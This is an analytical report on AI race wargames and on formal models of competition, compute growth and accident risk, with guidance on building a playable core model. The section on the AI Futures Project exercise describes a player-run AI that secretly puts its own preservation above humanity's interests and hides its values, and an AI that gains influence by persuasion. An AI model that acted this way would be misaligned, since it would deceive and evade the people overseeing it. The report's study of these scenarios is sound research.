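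Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, but they did this for 17 games, or 40 per cent. For about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report to the client. The fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then listed answers to three broad questions, and the group sorted the answers into clusters on a virtual board. The findings are therefore what three people remembered and agreed on. Most describe frequency with phrases such as "often" or "in a few games", and the study has no count of how many games showed each pattern.

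Several of the patterns also have a rule or a habitual ruling behind them:

| Pattern | What the players did | What the rules or the facilitator supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race when research is public | Poached talent and chose projects that would speed up later research | Victory for developing transformative AI safely |
| Parties to a treaty defect | Secretly chose to comply or to cheat | The facilitator put the choice to each party and judged how easy cheating would be |
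| China nationalises its companies fully, and the United States doesn't | Both governments tried | American attempts had to pass extra checks, standing for Congress or the courts |
| Global stability drops from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Attacked each other and left problems unsolved | New technologies arrived with problems already attached |

The finding on nationalisation is the clearest case of a result that repeats the facilitators' own assumption. They believed before the games began that an American president would struggle to seize Microsoft, which may well be true, and they ruled accordingly. The treaty finding is more mixed. Players did choose to cheat, even after putting effort into an agreement. But a facilitator who takes each team aside and asks whether it would like to defect suggests the idea, and a team that had never considered cheating then has to decide whether to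 do it.

Other patterns came more from the players' choices. The side in second place often attacked a side that was about to finish first. Teams that trailed in research but led in cyber power stole what they needed, sometimes in the last minutes of play. Companies told governments that safety was important, then neglected it until the end. The rules allowed these actions but did not require them, though they gave every team a cyber score and a reason to use it.

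The facilitators report that no team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though they explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well and had made them during the game. This is some evidence about how people behave once they are in a race, but the game's incentives could also explain it. Teams usually deployed in the last turn, when waiting meant finishing without a win and a catastrophe had no consequences for the players outside the game. The Chinese team in the online game did spend years validating its system, but by then it had no rivals left. The facilitators also recall games that went well because the players paused before transformative AI was within reach.

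The facilitators concluded that players portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. This conclusion calls for particular caution because it mostly reflects how Europeans and Americans with an interest in AI risk imagine the Chinese government. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and the rest in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. None took place in China, and many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

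Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The three facilitators had helped design the game and also wrote the study. They compared notes throughout the four years, so their similar recollections are not independent observations. They recruited groups by word of mouth and pooled online and in-person games, though players were more engaged and inventive in person. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that people in online games tend to start checking their email. The study also excludes games with the "policy tree", a menu of measures for governing AI that the designers added in 2023. One of the study's main complaints is that governments were slow and reactive, but it can't show whether a list of policies would have made them less so.

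### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts much later in the race than Intelligence Rising, and it moves faster. The version on the project's *About Us* page starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that date because they regard it as the last point in their scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. They had run the exercise more than thirty times, for eight to fourteen people over four hours. A later version starts in January 2028 with an AI that can work like a remote employee, according to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, and a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain.

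AI capability in the exercise follows a published forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes becoming more capable each round at the pace of that forecast. The project drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises when writing the scenario, so the forecast and the exercise are not independent. Most runs end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but this isn't evidence for the forecast's timing because the organisers built that timing into the exercise.

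Players can still change the pace of development, at least by stopping it. In a variant called "Plan A", an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. The effect of smaller actions is less clear. If a company moved a tenth of its compute from capability to safety, a core model would calculate how long that delayed the next system. The published descriptions of the exercise contain no such rule, so the facilitator presumably decides how much the forecast slips, if at all.

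Compute is a more important measure of power here than in Intelligence Rising. In one game, the AI systems in a single company's data centres made up about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AI systems controlled about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. These figures are one organiser's rough recollections. Compute shares affected play because players treated a faction's share as the size of its workforce.

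The same game shows what explicit arithmetic could add. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important because each month's chip production was now larger relative to the compute that remained. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 2 a month, or 2 per cent of the stock. If an attack destroys 60 units, the same output is 5 per cent of the remaining 40, and whoever controls the factories will dominate the rebuilding. The people in that game noticed the effect, but a less experienced group or a facilitator working from memory might have missed it.

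Safety depends on a dice roll at the start, and then on whether the other players detect the AI's values. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler had to act on those values in secret while the other players tried to work them out. No person can play this part properly, and Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have had better plans. The facilitator has to make up the difference by deciding, for example, how persuasive the AI is. In another game, the AI gained a great deal of influence by persuasion before it was superhuman at it, and a participant doubted afterwards that real systems would be so convincing.

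The "Optimal China" game reversed the roles of Plan A. The Chinese government was now the competent and worried one, and it found both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AIs won easily. A participant in both games attributed the difference in outcome to bargaining power. In Plan A, the United States could expect to win the race if talks failed, so China was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China couldn't win support for a counterproposal even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, China led on safety but was behind on compute, and it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't mind the risk.

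The explanation is plausible, but it comes more from the starting distribution of compute than from anything the players found out. It also rests on one game of each kind, and the AI's values were drawn anew for each game. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, thought the Chinese players could have been bolder and wanted to try again. With a core model, the organisers could swap the two countries' compute, keep everything else the same and see whether the worried government still failed.

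Animal-welfare campaigners adapted the exercise in 2025, and their games also ended with the United States and China close to war. The similar ending is weak evidence because the adapted version kept the American and Chinese governments and the accelerating AI companies, and mainly added new roles.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project advertised for a developer to build an online version. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play, with language models taking the other roles so that no facilitator was needed. The project does not appear to have released it. The plan was to combine the scenario and its background research with language models and unspecified "game elements", so even a finished version might not have had a core model.

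### Games with little or no model

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises don't use a model because their purpose doesn't require one. Each exercise lasts two hours and has two turns. In the Robot Insurgency scenario (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025), ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council after a massive cyberattack. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. This is scripted, so it happens whatever they recommended in the first turn.

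In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and then an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in a separate *Infinite Potential* report. Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of that advantage to reach an understanding with China.

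With a fixed script, every group faces the same crisis, so differences between groups come from the participants. But the exercise can't show whether their advice would have worked. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what information, capabilities and plans officials would look for in a crisis, and a simulated result would add little to the answer. The format is easy enough to repeat often. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year.

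The Endgame let players change almost everything, with few constraints. Its designer, D. Scott Phoenix, wanted rules that people could learn quickly. Teams played governments, AI companies, investors, the public and the AI itself, and the facilitator resolved their actions over three rounds. A game designer who took part writes in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that The Endgame did not try to model resources. A company could release a new AI model just by declaring it. Players didn't know whether building a chip factory used up their turn, or what would happen if two teams wanted incompatible things. The team playing the public spent two rounds complaining and then attempted a coup, which nobody resolved.

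The participant proposed a second version with five resources (fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital) and a risk attached to every new AI model. Another person, who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project exercise, thought they had learned about as much from each, although one took an hour and a half and the other more than six hours. This player was frustrated that the facilitator in both games had to improvise quick decisions, so the success of a creative strategy depended on the facilitator's first reaction to it.

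One newer game uses an AI instead of a person to make these calls, but doesn't add a core model. In a simulation by the firm Contrary Research, five teams submit private decisions in a world that borrows from AI 2027. An AI game master processes them all at once, updates the state of the world and narrates the results. Success therefore depends on how the language model rates each team's strategy. The organisers advertise that there are no dice and no luck, and that success depends on strategy, negotiation and anticipating the other teams, but the same decisions might get a different ruling if the teams submitted them twice.

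As of December 2026, no published AI race game appears to have a core model that calculates compute, capability and accident risk from the teams' decisions. A private one may exist, since few organisers publish their full rules, and even those of Intelligence Rising are only partly public. Intelligence Rising's research rules are the closest published example, but they don't track compute as a separate stock or give a formula for how safety work changes the chance of disaster. A designer who wants those equations has to look to published models of technology races and economic growth.

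## Choosing a race model for the game

Two kinds of published model could supply the equations for a core model. Strategic race models describe how competitors trade safety for speed, and growth models describe how money, compute and research produce more capable AI. A hybrid game usually needs parts of both. A typical strategic model doesn't include chips, so nothing in it changes if the Chinese government subsidises a chip factory. If the American company moves 10 units from safety to capability, a typical growth model can calculate the faster progress but not the danger, because it leaves out accidents and usually has no rival.

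### How competitors trade safety for speed

The standard starting point is a model of a single, one-off race, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down in a few lines. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu). Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and receives a score:

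score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference because their systems never get built. When µ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions, because teams differ in capability by much more than the one point a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

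The payoffs are 1 for a team that succeeds, 0 for everyone after a disaster, and 1 − *e* for a team that sees a rival succeed. The letter *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses

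*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows any capability, the formulas give no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent, and if both capabilities are public, it is 42 per cent. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in precautions would put it ahead, so the leader cuts its own precautions to stay in front. The number of teams can matter even more. With five teams instead of two, the risk when no team knows any capability rises from zero to 60 per cent.

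In a one-off race, a team cannot respond to what its rival did. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over *W* rounds of development. A team that plays Safe gives up some payoff each round and moves at speed 1. A team that plays Unsafe gives up nothing and moves faster, say at speed 1.5, so it needs only *W*/1.5 rounds. Teams earn a small benefit every round, and the winner takes a large prize at the end, which teams share if they tie. A team that was unsafe throughout suffers a disaster with probability *p*, and one that was unsafe half the time with probability *p*/2. Monitors also have some chance each round of catching an unsafe team, which then earns nothing for that round.

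Each of the 100 competitors in this model uses one of three fixed strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then repeating the rival's last move. Competitors tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well rather than calculate their best choice.

When the finish is near, the prize is so large that the other earnings hardly matter, and the main result needs only short arithmetic. Count half the prize as one point, and write *v* for the speed of an unsafe team. Two safe teams get one point each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, gets it *v* times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*, so it averages 2*v*(1 − *p*) points while the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams get *v*(1 − *p*) each. Everyone is therefore better off in a safe population when

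*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But safety spreads by imitation only if safe players do better across both kinds of opponent, which requires 1 > 3*v*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds for the chance of disaster are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, everybody would gain from safety, but the population still drifts towards unsafe play. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, 81 per cent of the population ended up always unsafe when the chance of disaster was 75 per cent, and nobody did when it was 90 per cent. In a long race, the conditionally safe strategy does much better and can keep unsafe play down even when monitors rarely catch anyone.

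The disaster in this model wipes out the winnings of the team that cut corners but doesn't affect its rival, so it resembles a product recall more than a catastrophe. A game in which everyone loses needs the shared disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Its main component is a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve. A company can then keep the same performance and gain the extra safety, or accept more risk in exchange for a more powerful system. Economists call the second response risk compensation, and competition strengthens it. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a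 puzzle in which every company learns how to make its AI safer, yet the AI they deploy is as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that programmed the app with Trager, explains when a safety breakthrough reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety may already have reached the point where further performance is too expensive. If so, they can't trade the extra safety for more performance, and risk falls. Small breakthroughs therefore reduce risk most reliably among careless companies, and may only encourage moderately careful ones to go faster. A breakthrough can raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the winner is decided and how the improvement scales, and Modeling Cooperation considers this unlikely in practice. A user can set the parameters of two scenarios in the app and compare the results on a graph, which is an easy way to learn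 the model before deciding whether to build a game on it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft by three of the same researchers, describes a version with turns. Two states gain technical knowledge by chance from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy either a powerful version that is more likely to win or a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster for both sides. A state that is hopelessly behind tends not to gamble. The dangerous case is a capable state that is somewhat behind and very hostile to its opponent. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state that is behind catches up. The attacks by runners-up in Intelligence Rising loosely fit this pattern, though that game gave its players weapons that the model doesn't include.

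### How compute and research produce capability

None of these strategic models explains where capability comes from. Of the candidates, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, explains this most completely. In GATE, investment pays for chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute lets AI automate more kinds of work, which increases economic output, and part of that output funds more investment.

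Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms double the efficiency, 100 chips do the work of 200. A company can run better software on every chip it already owns, but it has to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. In a game, a team that steals its rival's algorithms should therefore benefit much sooner than one that pays for chip research.

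Each kind of efficiency improves according to the same formula:

growth rate = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × research spending^λ

The first parameter, θ, scales the whole expression. A positive φ makes further gains harder as the easy ones run out, and λ sets how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. GATE's default λ for hardware is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10 per cent. A facilitator working by instinct would probably give the team a much larger increase. GATE also makes chips more expensive when the world tries to expand its stock of them quickly, which would prevent some of the unrealistically fast build-up seen in SAFE.

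GATE models a single planner with no competitors. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, compute, hardware research and software research, and splits the compute between training new systems and running existing ones. A program searches for the plan that gives the most valuable stream of consumption, typically over 80 years. Epoch AI lists the lack of market structure and strategic behaviour among AI firms as a significant limitation.

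The AI Futures Model, released by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, focuses on a narrower loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its main inputs are projections of the compute and human staff available to the leading AI company. As the company's AI systems improve, they automate more of its coding, and later its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model outputs dates for a series of milestones. These include the Automated Coder, which is an AI that the company would rather keep than its human programmers, and, much later, superintelligence.

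The most recent version, as of late November 2026, came out in August with Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The earlier version dated the Automated Coder by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The new one can also use the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, or the revenue of AI companies. More usefully for a game, the model now simulates the training of the leading system, so a better algorithm has no effect until the company has trained a system with it. The researchers say this lets them predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. If a government team capped its company's compute, the model could calculate the delay. But the forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, and the model follows one leading project, not several rivals. It also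 has no equation for accidents.

The same update contains a much smaller model with three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A facilitator can work this out on paper in front of the players and show that a treaty that doubled the doubling time would delay the Automated Coder by another 21 months.

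An intermediate option comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. The central equation is

growth of software efficiency = (human labour ÷ share of tasks not automated)^α × compute^ζ × software efficiency^(1 − β)

If AI automates half the tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much. If it automates 90 per cent, they can do ten times as much. The exponents α and ζ reduce the benefit of adding labour and compute, and β makes further improvements harder to find. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100 per cent.

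Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds deals with the point at which humans stop limiting AI progress. It introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which divides AI research into many tasks and calculates how automating them feeds back into progress. Epoch AI's researchers wrote a mathematical description of the model and built an interactive version, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI's public code, *Full Takeoff Model*, comes with a warning that it is unfinished and needs cleaning up.

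Davidson has also studied whether software could keep accelerating without any new chips. METR's equation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, and more efficient software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. The labour term then grows in line with software efficiency, and the growth *rate* of software is proportional to

software efficiency^(α − β)

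If α is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If β is larger, progress slows until someone adds chips. Nobody has settled which is larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an empirical estimate of such a condition, with feedback from the wider economy, as future work.

The answer affects how long the game's turns can be. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the last. A game with six-month turns will have one doubling in the first turn, one in the second, four in the third and an unlimited number in the fourth. Most of the race would then happen between two meetings of the teams, when they couldn't make any decisions. The designer has to shorten the turns as progress speeds up, or end the game before that point.

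### Models from 2026 that join growth and competition

Several papers from 2026 include competitors in a model of growing capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which builds on the AI Futures Project's milestones, is the closest to a team's decision sheet. In its model, a company divides its compute among serving customers, advancing the frontier and safety research, so compute used for safety is unavailable for the other two. Teams would understand that choice immediately, and the game would not need a separate exchange rate between money and chips.

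*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a research contest during a rapid takeoff, when every company shares the hazard that any of them creates. It separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. However, the calculation holds the companies' shares of research fixed, and changing those shares is one of the main things human teams would want to do.

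*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of compute growth and restraint between countries, gives governments more to do. They can propose an agreement, join it, comply with it and restart development, while a lagging country catches up. The paper acknowledges that the lagging country's research and safety programmes follow preset paths, that the stock of compute grows regardless of what anyone decides, and that the parameters are illustrative. Each country's valuation of the outcomes is also an input. In a hybrid game, people would run the lagging country's programmes and set the valuations, and the compute equation would need rebuilding so that a team's investment could affect the stock of compute.

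*Agreements Have a Clock* therefore comes closest to covering a whole AI race game, but it solves only part of the strategic problem. That limit is sensible for a paper, because a full solution with growing compute, several companies and two governments would be extremely hard to calculate. A game designer has less need of a full solution, because the equations only have to calculate the consequences of the decisions the teams write down.

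### Turning an equilibrium model into a playable one

To turn a race model into a game, the designer first removes the part that determines what the teams do, so that the players can decide instead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this is the formula *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). Each team writes its own *s* on its sheet, and the scoring and disaster rules stay. Han and colleagues' model loses its three strategies and the copying process but keeps the rounds, speeds, detection and disaster. In the safety-performance model, the curve stays and each team picks its own point on it. The facilitator could then announce a safety breakthrough halfway through and see whether the teams use it to be safer or to go faster. Risk compensation is a prediction about behaviour, so players who choose freely can contradict it.

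People may well not choose as the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing exactly how long the race would last. Falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. But the data did not support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk, or a role for the participants' measured attitudes to risk, whereas in Han's earlier model the probability of disaster moves the population from one behaviour to another. To fit the results, the researchers used a smaller model with a new strategy, "conditionally antisocial safe". The experiment was much simpler than a hybrid game, with two options and no teams, governments or talking, but it is still a reason to leave the equilibrium out of the core model and keep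 it for comparison with what the teams did.

Payoffs need more thought, because the briefing can reintroduce them. Writing in the American team's role sheet that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a human catastrophe sets enmity at 1. If the team then races, it has followed instructions. The designer could instead leave this out and measure enmity by asking each player, before and after the game, how bad a rival's success would be.

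Growth models also contain behavioural assumptions, though less obvious ones. METR's model has compute growing by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and human labour doubling every year. These figures are forecasts of how much compute companies will buy and how many people they will hire. If the teams make those decisions, the forecasts have to be removed. Otherwise the American company will receive both the chips it bought and the chips it was forecast to buy. The limits on supply should stay, because teams can't buy chips that haven't been made.

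GATE's planner is easier to remove than it looks, because Epoch AI already has a procedure for running the economy on a plan chosen separately. It uses this procedure for an optional version in which the planner underestimates the benefits of research. The program works out the plan that this planner would choose, holds that plan fixed, and then runs the economy forward under the correct equations. A hybrid game could use the same second step, with the players' decisions in place of the fixed plan. The designer would still have to let players decide one turn at a time and abandon their plans, and would have to split the single world stock of compute into a separate stock for each company, drawing on a shared supply. Epoch AI describes the part of GATE that turns investment into effective compute as easy to embed in other models, so a designer could take that part and leave out wages, consumption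 and population growth.

A one-off model also has to be divided into turns, and the accident rule is the easiest part to get wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a company that keeps its safety at 0.9 faces a single 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the facilitator applies the same rule in each of eight turns, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 57 per cent. Keeping the total at 10 per cent requires a risk of about 1.3 per cent per turn. The published rule was written for a race with a single deployment, so the designer has to choose between these per-turn risks by deciding whether every system a company deploys is dangerous or only the last and most powerful one.

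A turn-based game also needs a way to end. The simplest is to end it when a system reaches the level of capability at which it becomes decisive, and the designer could draw that level at random and keep it secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that real developers have a fair idea of their resources but don't know how hard advanced AI is to build, so they are effectively ignorant of their own capability. Keeping the level secret reproduces that ignorance. It also prevents the last-turn recklessness that probably affected Intelligence Rising, since nobody can be sure which turn is the last.

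If the rule that the highest score always wins seems too harsh for a close race, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a gentler one. With both sides pausing, the front-runner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the lead, σ is the uncertainty of the technology, and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With σ at 1, a lead of one unit gives a 73 per cent chance of winning. Halving the uncertainty raises that to 88 per cent. A company that skips precautions gets a boost whose size also depends on σ, so cutting corners pays best where small leads are decisive.

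Hidden information takes the most work to define. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or known to everyone. Teams in a game usually know something in between, so the designer has to specify what each team can see, how late and with how much error. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a convenient rule that a company's internal capabilities become visible, and start to produce profit and risk, only after a deployment lag. With a lag of one turn, if a company's capability has gone from 10 to 13 to 18, its rival sees 13. The facilitator can apply this rule without having to make up what each team sees, but a designer who thinks that systems are dangerous before release should delay the visibility but not the risk.

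A designer who sets a rule about how visible capabilities are may unintentionally decide in advance whether transparency helps in the game. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine, more information about capabilities increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, summarises work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The findings don't contradict each other, since the first concerns a single choice of safety and the second concerns restraint that has to last.

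### Comparing the candidates

The table shows what each model offers once people have taken over the choices.

| Model | Decisions players could make | State tracked | Accidents | Time step | Public code or tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Level of safety | None | The winner's system may fail, harming everyone | One-off | Formulas | No compute, budgets or time |
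| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe, each round | Progress and past safety | Harm the careless team | One round, of no set length | Formulas | No compute or shared catastrophe |
| Safety-performance tradeoff | A point on the curve | None | Less likely at higher safety | One-off | Web app | Capability doesn't build up |
| Stafford and colleagues | Wait or deploy, and which version | Each state's knowledge | More likely with powerful versions, harming both sides | One period, of no set length | Formulas | Knowledge grows by chance, not spending |
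| *GATE* | Division of output and of compute | Chips, efficiency, training and capital | None | One year | Interactive sandbox | One planner for the whole world |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Compute and staff of the leading project | Software, coding automation and research taste | None | Continuous | Interactive website | Many parameters and no rivals |
| METR | Compute and staff | Software and automated share | None | Continuous | Notebook | Never reaches full automation |
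| Full Takeoff Model | Spending on compute and research | Effective compute and automated tasks | None | Short numerical steps | Unfinished repository | No rivals, and hard to set up |

None of the models includes both accidents and compute, so most of the work of building a core model is converting a growth model's effective compute into the *c* in a strategic model's scoring rule. No published source gives that conversion for a playable game. The units of capability are also arbitrary. If companies typically differ by 50 points, a one-point gain from cutting corners will rarely change who wins, so everybody will be careful. If they typically differ by half a point, safety decides the race. The designer therefore sets µ by choosing a scale, perhaps without noticing.

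### Small models and large ones

A big advantage of a small model is that a facilitator can explain it at the table. When the American team asks why its accident risk doubled, the facilitator can point to the line responsible, and the team can argue with it. Nobody could do that for a model with 33 parameters during a half-hour turn. Players who can't follow the calculation have to trust it or ignore it, and the Mosaic games suggest that many will trust it.

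Large models can represent more of the moves players might try. A facilitator can represent a blockade of Taiwan in GATE by changing the cost and stock of chips, and a cap on compute in the AI Futures Model by changing the length of a training run. In a model with one number for capability, the facilitator would have to estimate how either move changes that number.

But large models can still omit something important. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its systems with new algorithms during a takeoff. Its makers found the omission themselves, corrected it, and warned that there might be others. Large models can also depend heavily on a single uncertain number. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, one parameter in the original version, which controls whether AI's progress on longer tasks keeps speeding up, could move the arrival of the Automated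 Coder from 2028 to 2049. A facilitator who left that setting at its default would still be making a choice that could greatly change the game.

Kwa spent about fifteen hours on the eight-parameter version and concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The smaller model's median run still has AI automating 99 per cent of AI research by around 2032. This supports using a simple model, but only weakly, because two models that give the same date on the current trend can give different results when a treaty halves the leading company's compute. Players spend most of a game pushing the world off its trend, so a designer should compare the models under those conditions.

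One compromise is to run a large model before the session for the decisions teams are most likely to make, and fit a small model to the results. The facilitator uses only the small model during the game. This resembles the Naval War College's practice of preparing look-up tables in advance, and it has the same weakness, which is that a team may do something the preparation didn't cover, such as shutting down all training for two years. The small model then has to extrapolate beyond the large model's results.

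The designer should choose which parts of the models to use based on the question the game is meant to answer. The ministry that wants to know whether inspectors make companies spend more on safety needs a game that models detection, but not the world economy. It could take the rounds and the chance of detection from Han and colleagues, the shared disaster from Armstrong and colleagues, and the equation for growth from METR. A game about chip export controls would need GATE's treatment of hardware much more than detection. Every combination has a weak account of how spending on safety affects risk. Armstrong and colleagues let a team choose its level of safety directly, and Han and colleagues offer only safe or unsafe. *Agreements Have a Clock* does connect the share of resources spent on safety to the resulting risk, but its calibration is illustrative, so the designer still has to decide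 how much safety a unit of spending buys.

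## Turning each team's decisions into compute, capability and accident risk

Once the designer has chosen the equations, the facilitator can calculate each turn in a spreadsheet, or more slowly with a calculator. The steps need a fixed order. If one facilitator applies an attack on a data centre before the turn's research and another applies it afterwards, they will get different results from the same sheets and equations.

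### A turn, step by step

One workable order is:

1. Every team hands in its sheet before any team learns anything new. A company's sheet divides up its effort, and a government's sheet lists its moves.
2. The facilitator checks each sheet against what the team owns.
3. The program applies the equations to all the companies at once.
4. The program draws the chance events, such as whether a theft succeeds or inspectors notice a breach.
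5. The facilitator applies the consequences of agreements and attacks.
6. The program works out which companies can deploy a system, and at what risk.
7. Each team receives its own report.
8. The facilitator saves a complete record.

Most mistakes on the sheets will be simple. A company in a hurry might write 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Dividing each figure by the total gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which keeps the company's priorities and avoids an argument, provided the teams know the rule beforehand. The game can handle shortages the same way. If the companies order 200 chips between them and the factories can make only 150, each company gets three-quarters of its order. The game should also have a rule about unused effort. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* tells players to assign all their researchers every turn, so nobody can save them for the end.

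Even under an agreement, the sheet has to record what a company really does, including any research it has promised not to do. If the spreadsheet rejects entries above an agreed limit, nobody can cheat, which builds in the assumption that treaties work. It is better to run the equations on the true figures, decide by a random draw whether the inspectors notice a violation, and apply the agreed penalty only if they do.

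The record should contain the sheets, the state of the world before and after each step, every random number, the version of the equations, any override, and the reports exactly as the teams received them. Designers tend to forget the reports, but a company that raced because it received a false estimate of its rival will look reckless if the record contains only the true figures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) recommends planning the data collection before the game, because analysts can only use data captured during play. A line on each sheet for the main reason behind the team's decision would take half a minute to fill in, and analysts could not work out that reason from the equations later.

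If organisers use a language model to turn the teams' written orders into numbers, the record also needs the original wording, the numbers and the exact language model used. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames relying on language models should not inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and lists opaque adjudication among the ways such games fail.

### An invented example

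The model below is an invention to show the arithmetic, and nobody has fitted its numbers to evidence. Each team has some compute, *C*, a level of capability, *K*, and a stock of completed safety research, *Z*. Capability and safety both start at zero. Every half-year, the team splits its effort into a share *x* for capability, a share *s* for safety and a share *b* for buying compute, which add up to 1. Then:

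new *K* = *K* + *x*√*C*

new *Z* = *Z* + *s*√*C*

new *C* = *C* × (1 + *b*)

Research output grows with the square root of compute, so a team needs four times the compute to do twice the research. This is a crude version of the diminishing returns in published growth models. Research uses the compute the team owned at the start of the turn, so new chips help only from the next turn.

In the runs below, a team deploys its system as soon as *K* reaches 3.9. The probability of an accident is then

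accident risk = exp(−4*Z*/*K*)

where exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. A team that has done no safety research is certain to have an accident. If its safety stock is half its capability the risk is 14 per cent, and if the two are equal it is 2 per cent.

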